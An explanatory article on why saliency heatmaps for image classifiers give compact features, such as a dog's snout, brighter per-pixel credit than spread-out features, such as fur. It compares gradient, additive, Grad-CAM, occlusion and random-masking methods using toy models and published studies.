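# Why Heatmap Explanations Favour Small Features over Spread-out Ones: The Snout-Fur Problem

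## What is the snout-fur problem, and what does "important" mean in a heatmap?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. The network computes a number for each class, called the class score, and predicts the class with the highest score. A heatmap, or saliency map, gives each pixel of the image a number for its influence on that output. Software displays these numbers as colour or brightness, usually beside the image or on top of it. Developers use heatmaps to find faults in a model, and in medical imaging a heatmap can show a doctor which part of a scan influenced the result.

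The snout-fur problem (an informal label, not an established term) concerns a common way of reading heatmaps. Suppose a network recognises dogs partly by the snout, which takes up a few hundred pixels, and partly by the fur, which takes up many thousands. The heatmap tends to show a bright snout on a dim body, and most people would conclude that the network depends mainly on the snout. They may be wrong, even when every number in the map is correct. The snout stands for any compact feature, meaning visual evidence contained in a small area, such as an eye or a watermark. The fur stands for spread-out features, meaning evidence distributed over a large area, such as texture, colour or blur.

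### Two families of method

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* sorts heatmap methods into gradient methods and perturbation methods. Gradient methods calculate, for every pixel, the rate at which the class score would change if that pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network yields all these rates at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave one of the earliest versions in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear score, in which each pixel has a fixed weight, and observed that the size of the weight defines the importance of the pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with the gradient as its weights. This definition covers the importance of each pixel separately and leaves open how to judge ten thousand pixels together.

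Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, recalls that such results were surprising at the time because it was far from clear that a dog classifier might depend on any small part of an image. The snout-fur problem casts doubt on the inference that a small bright patch in a heatmap means the network based its decision on a small part of the image.

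Some methods do more than rank pixels: they divide the output among them. The share of the output that a method credits to a pixel, a region or some other unit is its attribution. Dividing an output in this way requires a reference point, because credit for the presence of something only makes sense against its absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the reference input the baseline, and for object recognition they suggest a black image. Their own method, integrated gradients, goes in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, accumulates each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the result by the pixel's difference from its baseline value. The attributions then obey a rule called completeness:

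sum of all attributions = output for the image − output for the baseline

Any way of dividing credit among the pixels satisfies completeness if it adds up to the right total. The division also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel is identical to it and receives exactly zero credit. *XRAI* (2019) gives the example of a beetle whose dark pixels get no credit, although they may well matter.

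### Three meanings of "important"

When someone calls a feature important based on a heatmap, they may mean any of three quantities. Per-pixel attribution is the credit given to one pixel, which the map shows as colour. The regional total is the sum of the attributions of all pixels in a region. The removal effect is the change in the model's output when someone removes or replaces the whole feature. Measuring a removal effect takes only two runs of the model and no heatmap, but it requires choosing what to put in the feature's place.

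Regional totals have a respectable pedigree. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) points out that if pixel scores add up to the output, then so do the sums over any set of regions that together cover the image, so that one can move to a coarser level without losing anything. *XRAI* likewise starts from the premise that, of two regions, the one with the larger sum should matter more to the classifier. (Its algorithm then selects regions by their gain per unit of area, which is a different quantity.)

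A region's total credit can still differ from the effect of removing that region. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a function whose output is the smaller of two inputs. Suppose the baseline is 0 for both inputs and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the input with value 1 and nothing to the other. But setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so both removal effects equal 1. Shapley-Shubik, a rival method from economics, averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from baseline to actual value, and it credits each input with one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Redundancy can instead make the removal effect smaller than the credit. If part of a feature is enough to produce the output, removing some of the feature can change nothing, even though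 the feature as a whole received plenty of credit.

### A toy model

*Saliency Maps* identifies the lack of a ground truth for explanations as the main obstacle to judging them on real networks. An invented model avoids this problem because we can see how it works inside.

Take an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, the input size of Zeiler and Fergus's network. It contains a snout of 20 × 20 = 400 pixels and, separate from it, a patch of fur of 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels. Every pixel has the value 1 and the baseline is 0 everywhere. The model computes

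score = 1 × mean(snout) + 3 × mean(fur) = 1 + 3 = 4

and ignores the rest of the image. By construction, fur supplies three quarters of the score. Since a mean divides by the number of pixels, each snout pixel contributes 1/400 and each fur pixel 3/10,000.

| | Pixels | Per-pixel attribution | Regional total | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 400 | 0.0025 | 1 | 1 |
| Fur | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 3 | 3 |
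| Rest of the image | 39,776 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fur has three times the snout's weight in the score but 25 times its area, so each snout pixel on the heatmap is 25/3, or about 8.3, times as bright as each fur pixel. For the fur to look as bright as the snout, its weight would have to rise from 3 to 25 times the snout's, and it would then supply 96% of the score.

These numbers are all correct. Turning one snout pixel from 1 to 0 lowers the score by 0.0025, and doing the same to one fur pixel lowers it by 0.0003. Completeness also holds, since 400 × 0.0025 + 10,000 × 0.0003 = 4. But the toy model is an easy case for heatmaps. Because it is linear, its features do not interact, and a region's total in the heatmap equals the drop in score when that region is removed. Neither property is guaranteed in real networks.

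The gap is smaller in real photographs. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, studied 200 pictures of cats and dogs with VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and splits it at every layer among the units that contributed. The head covered 21% of the image (all figures are medians) and received 51% of the relevance that reached the pixels. Per unit of area, it received 2.5 times as much relevance as the rest of the body, and it received more in 198 of the 200 photographs. With a different propagation rule, the ratio was 2.1.

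The head also led on the total, with 42% of the output against 22% for the body, so density enlarged its lead rather than reversing the order, unlike in the toy model. Area could not have had a much larger effect, because the body covered only 26% of the image, hardly more than the head. Gibaru and Nyiri add that their shares describe the flow under the chosen rule and are not a causal test, so we cannot infer from them what would happen if the body disappeared.

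When regions differ more in size, totals tend to favour the larger ones. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019), a study of Alzheimer's classification from brain scans, first summed the relevance in each brain area and found that the sums correlated highly with the area's size. It therefore also divided each sum by the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in the area, which gives a measure it calls relevance density, but this measure is also biased by size.

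### Faulty method or correct density?

One view, the faulty-method view, is that when a reader looks at the toy heatmap and wrongly picks the snout, the method is at fault. An explanation should show what the model relies on, and the model relies on fur, but the map emphasises the snout.

On the density view, the toy heatmap is accurate, and the reader has mistaken a density for a total. A heatmap shows credit per pixel, much as a population density map shows inhabitants per square kilometre. Monaco is brighter than France on such a map, although France has far more people.

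Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, make a related distinction between an attribution method that distorts the model's operation and a display that distorts the attributions. Their evidence gives some support to the density view. In a photograph of a fireboat, an ordinary display made only about the top 500 pixels visible, and these held 7.7% of the total attribution. The rest was in pixels too dim to see. They treat a brightness of about 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 as indistinguishable from black, and one of about 50 as visible. If the toy snout has a brightness of 255, the fur has a brightness of about 31. A reader might just see the fur, but would be unlikely to guess that it holds three quarters of the total attribution.

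Readers seem to focus on the bright parts of a heatmap. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw saliency maps named features such as legs, tail and belly as important to the classifier much more often, while those without maps more often named background and colour. The study suggests that maps may prime people to give less weight to attributes that matter but are not highlighted. The participants' answers don't show whether the network used the background, so the maps influenced readers but did not necessarily mislead them.

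Google PAIR's 2022 interactive article *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* includes a demonstration that supports the faulty-method view. One of its cat-or-dog classifiers relied on the animal's colour, but the saliency maps appeared to highlight the face and body, which a viewer would probably take for sensible evidence. Another classifier had learned to detect a watermark in the corner of cat pictures, and the maps generally did highlight the watermark. We would expect this contrast between a spread-out cue and a compact one from the snout-fur problem. It is still weak evidence against the density view, because the comparison that included the colour model used only four images and an animal's colour is located on its face and body. A defender of the maps could reply that they highlighted the right place but didn't show which property of that place mattered.

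The two views imply different regional totals. If the density view is right, adding up the fur pixels should recover the true order of importance, as it must in the toy model because the score is linear. If the method itself is at fault, the fur's total will also be too low compared with the effect of removing the fur. Either view could be right for trained networks, and the answer may differ between methods.

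### Features with a location and properties without one

So far the spread-out feature has been a patch of fur, which has edges. A background also has edges, even if it fills most of the picture. One can outline it, add up the attributions inside, or cover it and run the model again, so all three meanings of importance apply to it.

Overall lightness is harder to show in a heatmap. Suppose the toy score had a third term, 3 × mean(all pixels). Each of the 50,176 pixels, including those of the snout and the fur, would gain about 0.00006. The map would include the credit for lightness, but mixed into every pixel, so no region's total would isolate it. Blur is harder still, because it depends on differences between neighbouring pixels. No single pixel is blurred or sharp, and a mask can't hide an image's blur without also hiding its contents.

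*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes this as a general limitation of heatmaps, which it considers poor at explaining attributes that are "not spatially localized, like size, color". It proposes generating altered versions of the image that change one attribute at a time. In its hypothetical example, if the pupils were larger, the probability of "cat" would fall by 10%. Although a pupil is a compact feature, its size is not a property of any one pixel. A heatmap that highlights the eye doesn't show whether the network responds to the eye's presence, colour or size.

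Fur has the same ambiguity. A patch of fur has a location, but its colour and texture share the same pixels, so covering the patch removes both. Separating them requires a property intervention, which changes one property of the image, keeps the rest, and measures the effect on the output. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions* (2026) does this for fur colour in a cats-versus-dogs task. It deliberately ties the colour to the label, then shifts the colour by degrees and records how the classifier's output changes.

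## Why do gradients and additive methods give each pixel of a large feature so little?

The toy model's fur is dim because the model's formula divides by the fur's area. A trained network contains no such formula, so we need an argument that works without one. Part of that argument is arithmetic about how heatmap methods share credit among pixels, which holds for any network. The rest depends on how the network combines the pixels of a large feature. Some ways of combining them make the fur dim, but others make it as bright as the snout, shrink it to a dot or remove it from the map.

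### Five ways to score a pixel

Write S for the class score and xᵢ for the value of pixel i. The plain gradient is

∂S/∂xᵢ

This rate of change measures sensitivity, which can differ a lot from contribution. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a forecast of capital, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, for someone who has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment, but the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

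Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, gives exactly these two contributions. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input became zero. (The multiplication also favours bright pixels over dark ones, which is a separate source of bias.)

Integrated gradients, with x for the image and x′ for the baseline, are

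(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂S/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

The Shapley value of pixel i, which is the credit the Shapley-Shubik method gives it, is the change in S when the pixel switches from its baseline to its actual value, averaged over all orders of switching. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Shapley values as a common standard for additive methods, whose attributions sum to the output apart from a constant. Computing these values exactly for pixels is infeasible. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the pixels of a 100 × 100 image can be switched in 10,000! orders, and that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, whereas integrated gradients need 20 to 300.

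In layer-wise relevance propagation, under the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit j with relevance Rⱼ passes to each unit i that feeds it

(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what i sent to j and zⱼ is everything that j received. If a unit has relevance 8 and received 3 from one source and 1 from another, it hands back 6 and 2. The total stays constant from layer to layer, except that bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its input) absorb some of it.

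This rule often gives the same map as gradient times input, even though it looks unrelated to gradients. Many networks use the ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that if the ReLU is a network's only nonlinearity, relevance propagation with the basic rule equals gradient times input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes the same resemblance in its own networks, where a fairly large stabilising term in the denominator made the result smoother.

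On a linear model with a zero baseline, all the additive methods give each pixel its weight times its value, so they all produce the same toy heatmap. The plain gradient produces it too, because every toy pixel has the value 1.

### Equal shares of a fixed total

The main result needs two rules, completeness and symmetry. Symmetry means that two pixels must receive the same attribution if swapping them never changes the model's output and they have the same value in the image and the same value in the baseline.

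Suppose a model responds to a single feature made of n interchangeable pixels, and the feature raises the score by c above the baseline. By symmetry every pixel receives the same amount, a. By completeness the amounts add up to c, so n · a = c, and

attribution per pixel = c/n

With two features there is a gap to close, because completeness fixes only the sum over the whole image and leaves open how much of it goes to the fur. The gap closes if the score is a snout part plus a fur part, with no pixel in both. Two further rules then apply. Linearity requires that the attributions for a sum of models be the sum of their attributions, and the dummy rule gives zero to any pixel that a model ignores. We can therefore treat each part as a model of its own, which gives c₁/n₁ for a snout pixel and c₂/n₂ for a fur pixel:

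brightness ratio = (c₁/c₂) × (n₂/n₁)

For the toy model this is (1/3) × (10,000/400) = 25/3, or about 8.3, as before.

The result so far is a theorem that covers any method obeying the four rules. Shapley values obey them. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) lists the same four as the axioms that single out Shapley values, though it calls completeness efficiency and also calls linearity additivity. Integrated gradients obey them too, and Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give rigorous proofs for completeness and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to meet such axioms, and give corrected versions. The c/n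 result still holds because it requires only that a method obey the rules.

Some popular variants don't guarantee equal credit for pixels that the model treats alike. Software for Shapley values often fills in missing pixels from a data set instead of a fixed baseline. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) uses a definition in which the values add up to the output minus the model's average output. Two pixels are then interchangeable only if they also vary in the same way across the data. Sundararajan and colleagues show that relevance propagation can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Outside the ReLU case, two interchangeable pixels may therefore receive different credit because the network connects them differently.

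The pixels in real fur are also not interchangeable, since some hairs lie in shadow and others catch the light. Without that symmetry, the fur may not be evenly dim, and a few pixels may be bright while the rest are even dimmer. But if the region's total is c, the *average* pixel still gets c/n, however unevenly the method divides the credit.

The separation into a snout part and a fur part is a stronger assumption. A network may count a snout as evidence for a dog only when there is fur around it, and then the contribution of the fur alone has no unique value. We can still call the region's total attribution c and divide it by n, but the result doesn't measure how much the model relies on the fur.

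Under the formula, a large feature such as fur is dimmer only when its contribution grows more slowly than its area. Shrikumar and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the contribution doesn't grow at all. Their example adds two inputs and passes the sum through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. When only one input is on, with a value of 100, it gets a credit of 0.5. When both are on, each gets 0.25, because one input was already enough to bring the output to its maximum. They recommend attributing the sum before the sigmoid, where each active input gets a credit of 100. For the same reason, a heatmap of the probability of "dog" can dilute a large feature more than a heatmap of the class score.

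### How the network combines the pixels

The table shows what happens to n pixels, each with a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, when a model combines them in four ways. The output is 1 in every case except the maximum, where it is just above 1.

| Output of the model | Plain gradient per pixel | Integrated gradients per pixel | Shapley value per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the pixels | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
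| Maximum, one pixel being slightly brighter | 1 for that pixel, 0 for the rest | Everything to that pixel | 1/n, plus a little extra for that pixel |
| Product of the pixels | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| 1 if any pixel is on: min(1, sum) | 0 | 1/n | 1/n |

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position of the image and records each detector's responses in a grid called an activation map. Pooling then condenses each map. ResNet18, a standard classifier, pools by averaging each final map over all its positions, so all activations in that layer get an equal share of the gradient, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele note in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*.

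The toy model divides by the area of the fur, but ResNet18's global average pooling divides by the area of the whole map. Suppose a fur detector and a snout detector respond equally strongly and have the same weight, and the fur covers 25 times as many positions. The fur then adds 25 times as much to the score, and its positions are just as bright as the snout's, so global average pooling doesn't create the size effect by itself. To add only three times as much, the fur must have a weaker response or a smaller weight at each position, which brings back the ratio of 8.3.

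**Maxima.** Max pooling keeps only the largest response and sends the whole gradient back to the position that produced it. If a model took the maximum over 10,000 fur pixels, one with the value 1.01 and the rest with the value 1, the gradient map would show the fur as a single dot. Integrated gradients would do the same, because that pixel remains the largest all the way along the line from the baseline. Shapley values divide the first 1.00 equally among all the pixels and give the extra 0.01 to the brightest. The other pixels together then get 99% of the credit, but the dot still stands out on a heatmap because it gets 0.0101 and each of the others gets 0.0001.

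In real networks, max pooling usually works on small windows, so it leaves many dots instead of one. Rao and colleagues found a checkerboard-like pattern in the gradients at the final convolutional layer of VGG11, another standard classifier, and traced it to the max pooling that follows. As the gradients pass back to the image, each dot widens to the patch of pixels that its position responds to.

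A product of pixels is a simple model of a feature that counts only when all of it is present. The gradient for one pixel is the product of all the others, which is 1 here, so it doesn't shrink as the feature grows. If the score were the product of the 400 snout pixels plus three times the product of the 10,000 fur pixels, each fur pixel would be three times as bright in the heatmap as each snout pixel. The fur gradients would add up to 30,000, although the fur would contribute only 3 to the score. This is possible because the plain gradient doesn't obey completeness.

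Integrated gradients bring back the penalty on large features. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the image, every pixel has the value α and the gradient for each pixel is αⁿ⁻¹, which averages 1/n over the whole line. Shapley values also give each pixel 1/n, because the output appears only when the last pixel switches on, and each pixel is last in 1/n of all orders.

**Any pixel suffices.** In the last row of the table, the detector is saturated. With thousands of pixels on, the sum is so far above the threshold that a small change to any pixel has no effect. Every gradient is zero, so the fur vanishes from the map even though it supplies the whole output. Integrated gradients still give the fur credit, because the output rises during the first 1/n of the line before levelling off. Shapley values credit the pixel that switches on first, which again comes to 1/n per pixel.

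Saturation also occurs in trained networks. In *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps*, Gu and Dong (2020) studied networks that turn low-resolution images into sharper ones. They changed the input gradually from a baseline to the actual image and recorded how strongly edges and textures appeared in the output. The curve had flat stretches, where gradients are a poor guide to what matters. A black baseline made this worse, because an image halfway to black still has all its texture. They therefore used a blurred image as the baseline and reduced the blur step by step. Fur presumably saturates more easily than a snout because more of its pixels are redundant, but Gu and Dong did not compare features by size.

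Deleting one pixel destroys the output of the product but leaves the output of the any-pixel detector unchanged, yet integrated gradients and Shapley values both produce the same dim, even patch for the two functions. Ancona and colleagues explain that something like this has to happen because one number per pixel leaves too little freedom to represent interactions between pixels.

### Weights of equal norm

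The weights that the network learns also affect how fast a feature's contribution grows with its area. Suppose a network has one linear detector for a 400-pixel snout and another for 10,000 pixels of fur. Each detector has equal weights on all its pixels, and both have an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of 1. The norm of n equal weights w is w√n, so each snout pixel has a weight of 1/√400 = 0.05 and each fur pixel a weight of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Each snout pixel is therefore 5 times as bright as each fur pixel, although the fur has 25 times the area.

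The main formula gives the same answer. With all pixels at 1, the snout detector outputs 400 × 0.05 = 20 and the fur detector outputs 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, so the ratio is (20/100) × 25 = 5. The fur supplies five sixths of the combined output, but each of its pixels is a fifth as bright as a snout pixel.

Equal norms are an assumption. Training often includes a penalty on the squared weights, which discourages large norms but does not make them equal. A convolutional network also has no separate weight for each fur pixel in its early layers, since it applies the same detectors everywhere. The ratio of 5 is best taken as one point on a scale. If two features differ only in area, and contributions grow in proportion to nᵖ, then

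brightness ratio = (n₂/n₁)¹⁻ᵖ

For the toy areas, p = 0 (the contribution doesn't depend on area) gives 25, p = ½ (equal norms) gives 5, and p = 1 (every pixel adds the same evidence) gives 1. The value of p is an empirical property of the network that no axiom fixes, and it may differ between fur, background and colour within the same network.

### What Grad-CAM's coarse grid changes

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that scores positions in the final convolutional layer instead of pixels. For each activation map hₖ, it averages the gradient over all positions, which gives one coefficient αₖ for the whole map. The heat at a position is the sum of all αₖ · hₖ there, with negative totals set to zero. Bau remarks that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification and is used because it works well in practice.

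*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) examines a network whose final maps have 14 × 14 cells, which software then enlarges to 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. A snout of 20 × 20 pixels touches at least 4 cells and a fur patch of 100 × 100 pixels touches at least 49, so the fur's area falls from 25 times the snout's to about 12 times. If each feature's credit spread evenly over the cells it touches, the toy snout would be about 4 times as bright as the fur instead of 8.3 times, mainly because the grid spreads the snout's credit beyond its edges.

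Blurring a pixel map has a similar effect. Rao and colleagues smoothed integrated gradients for VGG11 and measured how well the maps located the right part of a composite image. A kernel 129 pixels wide raised the rank correlation across images between these scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.34 to 0.80. The same kernel would reverse the order in the toy heatmap, making the centre of the fur about 1.5 times as bright as the centre of the snout.

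Grad-CAM's effect on the c/n rule depends on the layers after the grid. If they average each map over all positions, as in ResNet18, the gradient is the same everywhere and averaging it changes nothing. Each cell still gets c/n, with n now counting cells. But suppose the later layers average each feature over its own area, as the toy model does, and each feature has its own map with a response of 1. The gradient is then 3/n in each of the n fur cells and 0 elsewhere, and its average over all 196 cells is 3/196. For the snout the average is 1/196. The size of the feature cancels out, so each fur cell is three times as bright as each snout cell.

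Grad-CAM's averaging can also put heat on parts of the image that the network does not use. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a network that could not use the bottom 24% of the image, and it still classified 66.5% of test images correctly. They then showed it images with one object in the visible part and another in the hidden part. On their two data sets, the L2 norm of the heat in the hidden part was 22.7% and 21.6% of the whole map's. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of averaging the gradients, put no heat there. A Grad-CAM map can therefore show a whole coat of fur as important when the network uses only part of it.

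### How well trained networks fit the assumptions

Ancona and colleagues set random groups of inputs to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of each group's attributions. A shallow text classifier behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed on it. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of an attribution wrong, and the heatmaps were full of fine-grained noise. In such a heatmap, the fur may contain positive and negative pixels that largely cancel. If the software displays absolute values, the fur will look brighter than c/n, and its brightness will reflect the noise as much as the fur's contribution.

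Completeness requires attributions to add up to the output. In networks built from piecewise linear parts such as ReLUs, gradient times input meets this requirement only if one ignores the bias terms, and Rao and colleagues found signs that these can matter a great deal. Smoothing made integrated gradients much more like Grad-CAM on both of their networks, but it did little for gradient times input on ResNet18, where the correlation rose only from 0.14 to 0.18. They suspected that batch normalisation, which re-centres the values between layers, shifts much of the evidence into the biases. Smoothing also stopped helping on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. In such networks, the pixels of the fur may receive less than the fur's full contribution even before it is divided by area.

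We can roughly check the ratio formula against Gibaru and Nyiri's photographs of cats and dogs. Using the head's and the body's shares of output and area, the formula gives (42/22) × (26/21), or about 2.4, close to the 2.5 they measured (medians need not multiply exactly). Area accounts for a factor of only 1.2. We can't infer p from this agreement, because the formula holds by arithmetic when c is itself a heatmap total. To estimate p, we would need features of very different sizes whose effect on the network is known independently of the heatmap.

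## Why do occlusion and masking methods also favour compact features?

Additive methods can make a large feature dim because they divide its credit among many pixels. Perturbation methods don't need to divide credit, but they show the effect of removing the fur, and so avoid the size problem, only if they hide a part of the image about as large as the fur. Usually the hidden part is much smaller.

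Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove features, which aspect of the model's behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effects. The third choice matters most for the size problem. Sliding occlusion removes one patch at a time. RISE hides many random parts at once and averages the outputs. Mask optimisation searches for a small region with a large effect.

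These methods date from 2013 to 2019. In 2022, Sakowicz's *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* counted LIME and SHAP among the most popular general-purpose methods. Both score whole segments when applied to images. Occlusion and RISE still appear in current overviews. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists occlusion as the simplest perturbation method, and *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) includes RISE in a survey of explanations for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. The optimised masks are mainly of historical interest here, because their formula explicitly favours small regions.

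### A patch that slides across the image

Zeiler and Fergus used sliding occlusion on the Pomeranian. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes how the software turns the results into a heatmap by adding the drop in output at each patch position to every pixel the patch covered.

Covering the snout with a black patch of 20 × 20 pixels lowers the toy score from 4 to 3, a drop of 1. The same patch placed inside the fur removes 400 of 10,000 pixels, or 4%, and lowers the score by 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. The ratio between the two drops is 8.3, the same as for gradients, because a patch of fixed size measures evidence per unit area. Adding up overlapping patches lowers the ratio to about 4.7 at the centre of the snout, since many of the patches that cover this point miss part of the snout.

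A large enough patch gives the fur a bigger drop than the snout. The drop for the snout can't exceed 1, but the drop for the fur grows with the patch until it reaches 3. The two are equal when the patch hides 3,333 fur pixels, which takes a square about 58 pixels wide. A patch of 100 × 100 pixels can remove all the fur at once, which produces the full drop of 3.

Redundancy makes small patches even less informative. Suppose half the fur is enough, so that the fur term is no longer 3 × mean(fur) but

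3 × min(1, 2v)

where v is the visible share of the fur. A 20 × 20 patch leaves 96% of the fur visible, so the drop is 0. The fur vanishes from the map, although removing all of it would still cost 3 points. It reappears only when the patch hides more than half of it.

| Width of the square patch | Largest drop, snout | Largest drop, fur | Largest drop, fur if half is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
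| 35 pixels | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 58 pixels | 1 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 82 pixels | 1 | 2.02 | 1.03 |
| 100 pixels | 1 | 3 | 3 |

(The table assumes that no patch touches both features.)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* relates this weakness to Shapley values. A Shapley value covers many combinations of visible and hidden features, but occlusion tests only one, in which everything outside the patch is visible. The network can then do without any single piece of redundant fur. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, similarly warn that the map may miss the influence of a combination of pixels that one patch cannot cover.

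More realistic replacements could make the problem worse. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a variant of occlusion, Prediction Difference Analysis, that fills the patch with content that is probable given the rest of the image. A patch surrounded by fur would most likely be filled with more fur, so we would expect hardly any drop in the score. A snout is probably harder to reconstruct from its surroundings.

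Patch size also matters in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and the map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. *Grad-CAM* compared widths from 10 to 90 pixels and chose 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. This criterion concerns how the map looks, not the size of the features the network uses. In the toy model, a 35-pixel patch still makes the snout appear 2.7 times as important as the fur.

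*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a user study, compared heatmap methods on tasks with features of different sizes. Occlusion and Grad-CAM, which both produce coarse maps, helped people most when the model relied on the background. Plain gradient maps did worst on that task but best on one with leaves, where the model used very fine details that the coarse maps blurred. The study's hypothesis is that gradient maps break up one large important area into many small ones, so people can't tell whether the model uses the whole area or a combination of details.

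However, large patches do not solve the problem in general. A patch 100 pixels wide over the toy snout also hides 9,600 pixels around it. In the toy model these can be empty, but on a real dog they would include the rest of the head and much of the coat, so we could no longer attribute the drop to the snout.

### Random masks

RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many parts of the image at once. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) define a pixel's importance as the network's average output over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. Their program draws a coarse grid, keeps each cell with a fixed probability and blacks out the others. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which gives the cells soft edges, and shifts it by a random distance. After running the network on thousands of masked images, the program adds up the masks, each weighted by the output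 it produced.

For the toy model, we can use cells of 20 × 20 pixels, ignore the soft edges and shifts, and keep each cell with probability one half. The snout fills one cell and the fur fills 25. If the snout is visible, the average score is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, because on average half the fur is visible. If the snout is hidden, the average is 1.5. The difference, 1, measures the effect of the snout cell. For a fur cell, the averages are 2.06 and 1.94, so the difference is 0.12. These differences are the same as for the 20-pixel patch.

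RISE does better than the patch when half the fur is enough. In about half the masks, fewer than half the fur cells are visible, and one more cell adds 0.24, twice its usual contribution. In the other masks, one more cell adds nothing. The average is again 0.12, so the 25 cells together get 25 × 0.12 = 3, the full effect of removing the fur. However, each fur cell still gets only 12% of the snout cell's score.

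This recovery depends on how much of the image the masks hide. If a tenth of the fur were enough for it to count, nearly every mask would leave that much visible, and the fur would vanish from the RISE map as well. If the fur counted only when all of it was visible, covering any patch of it would lower the score by the full 3 points, so sliding occlusion would make the fur *more* prominent than the snout. The fur would still not show up in the RISE map, because only one mask in about 34 million leaves all 25 cells visible.

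| How the fur counts | Effect of one fur patch (sliding occlusion) | Effect of one fur cell (RISE) | Effect of removing all the fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its visible area | 0.12 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Half is enough | 0 | 0.12 | 3 |
| A tenth is enough | 0 | almost 0 | 3 |
| Only if complete | 3 | almost 0 | 3 |

In all four cases, the effect of the snout is 1 under either method.

Sakowicz demonstrated a milder form of the last case, called feature slicing, on a photograph of several goldfish. When each fish had a cell to itself, the map showed which one the classifier recognised most confidently. After Sakowicz drew a cell border through that fish, a different fish became the brightest on the map. The random shifts in RISE reduce this effect for a compact feature, because some masks will leave it whole, but they can't do much for a feature larger than any cell.

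The size of the cells also affects the contrast. Sakowicz ran RISE with the original settings, which include a grid of 49 cells, so each cell is 32 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. A cell of that size inside the toy fur would have an effect of 0.31, so the snout would stand out by a factor of 3.3 instead of 8.3.

RISE also gives credit to cells that contain nothing relevant, which Sakowicz calls saliency misattribution. An empty cell is often visible together with the snout or the fur, so it gets a share of the score they produce. The published formula averages the output when a cell is visible but doesn't subtract the average when it is hidden. Under that formula, the toy scores are 2.5 for the snout, 2.06 for each fur cell and 2.00 for an empty cell. When Sakowicz raised the share of visible cells to 90% in a picture of a dog and a cat, the gap between the dog's cell and an irrelevant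 one shrank. The same change in the toy model raises an empty cell's score from 80% to 97% of the snout's.

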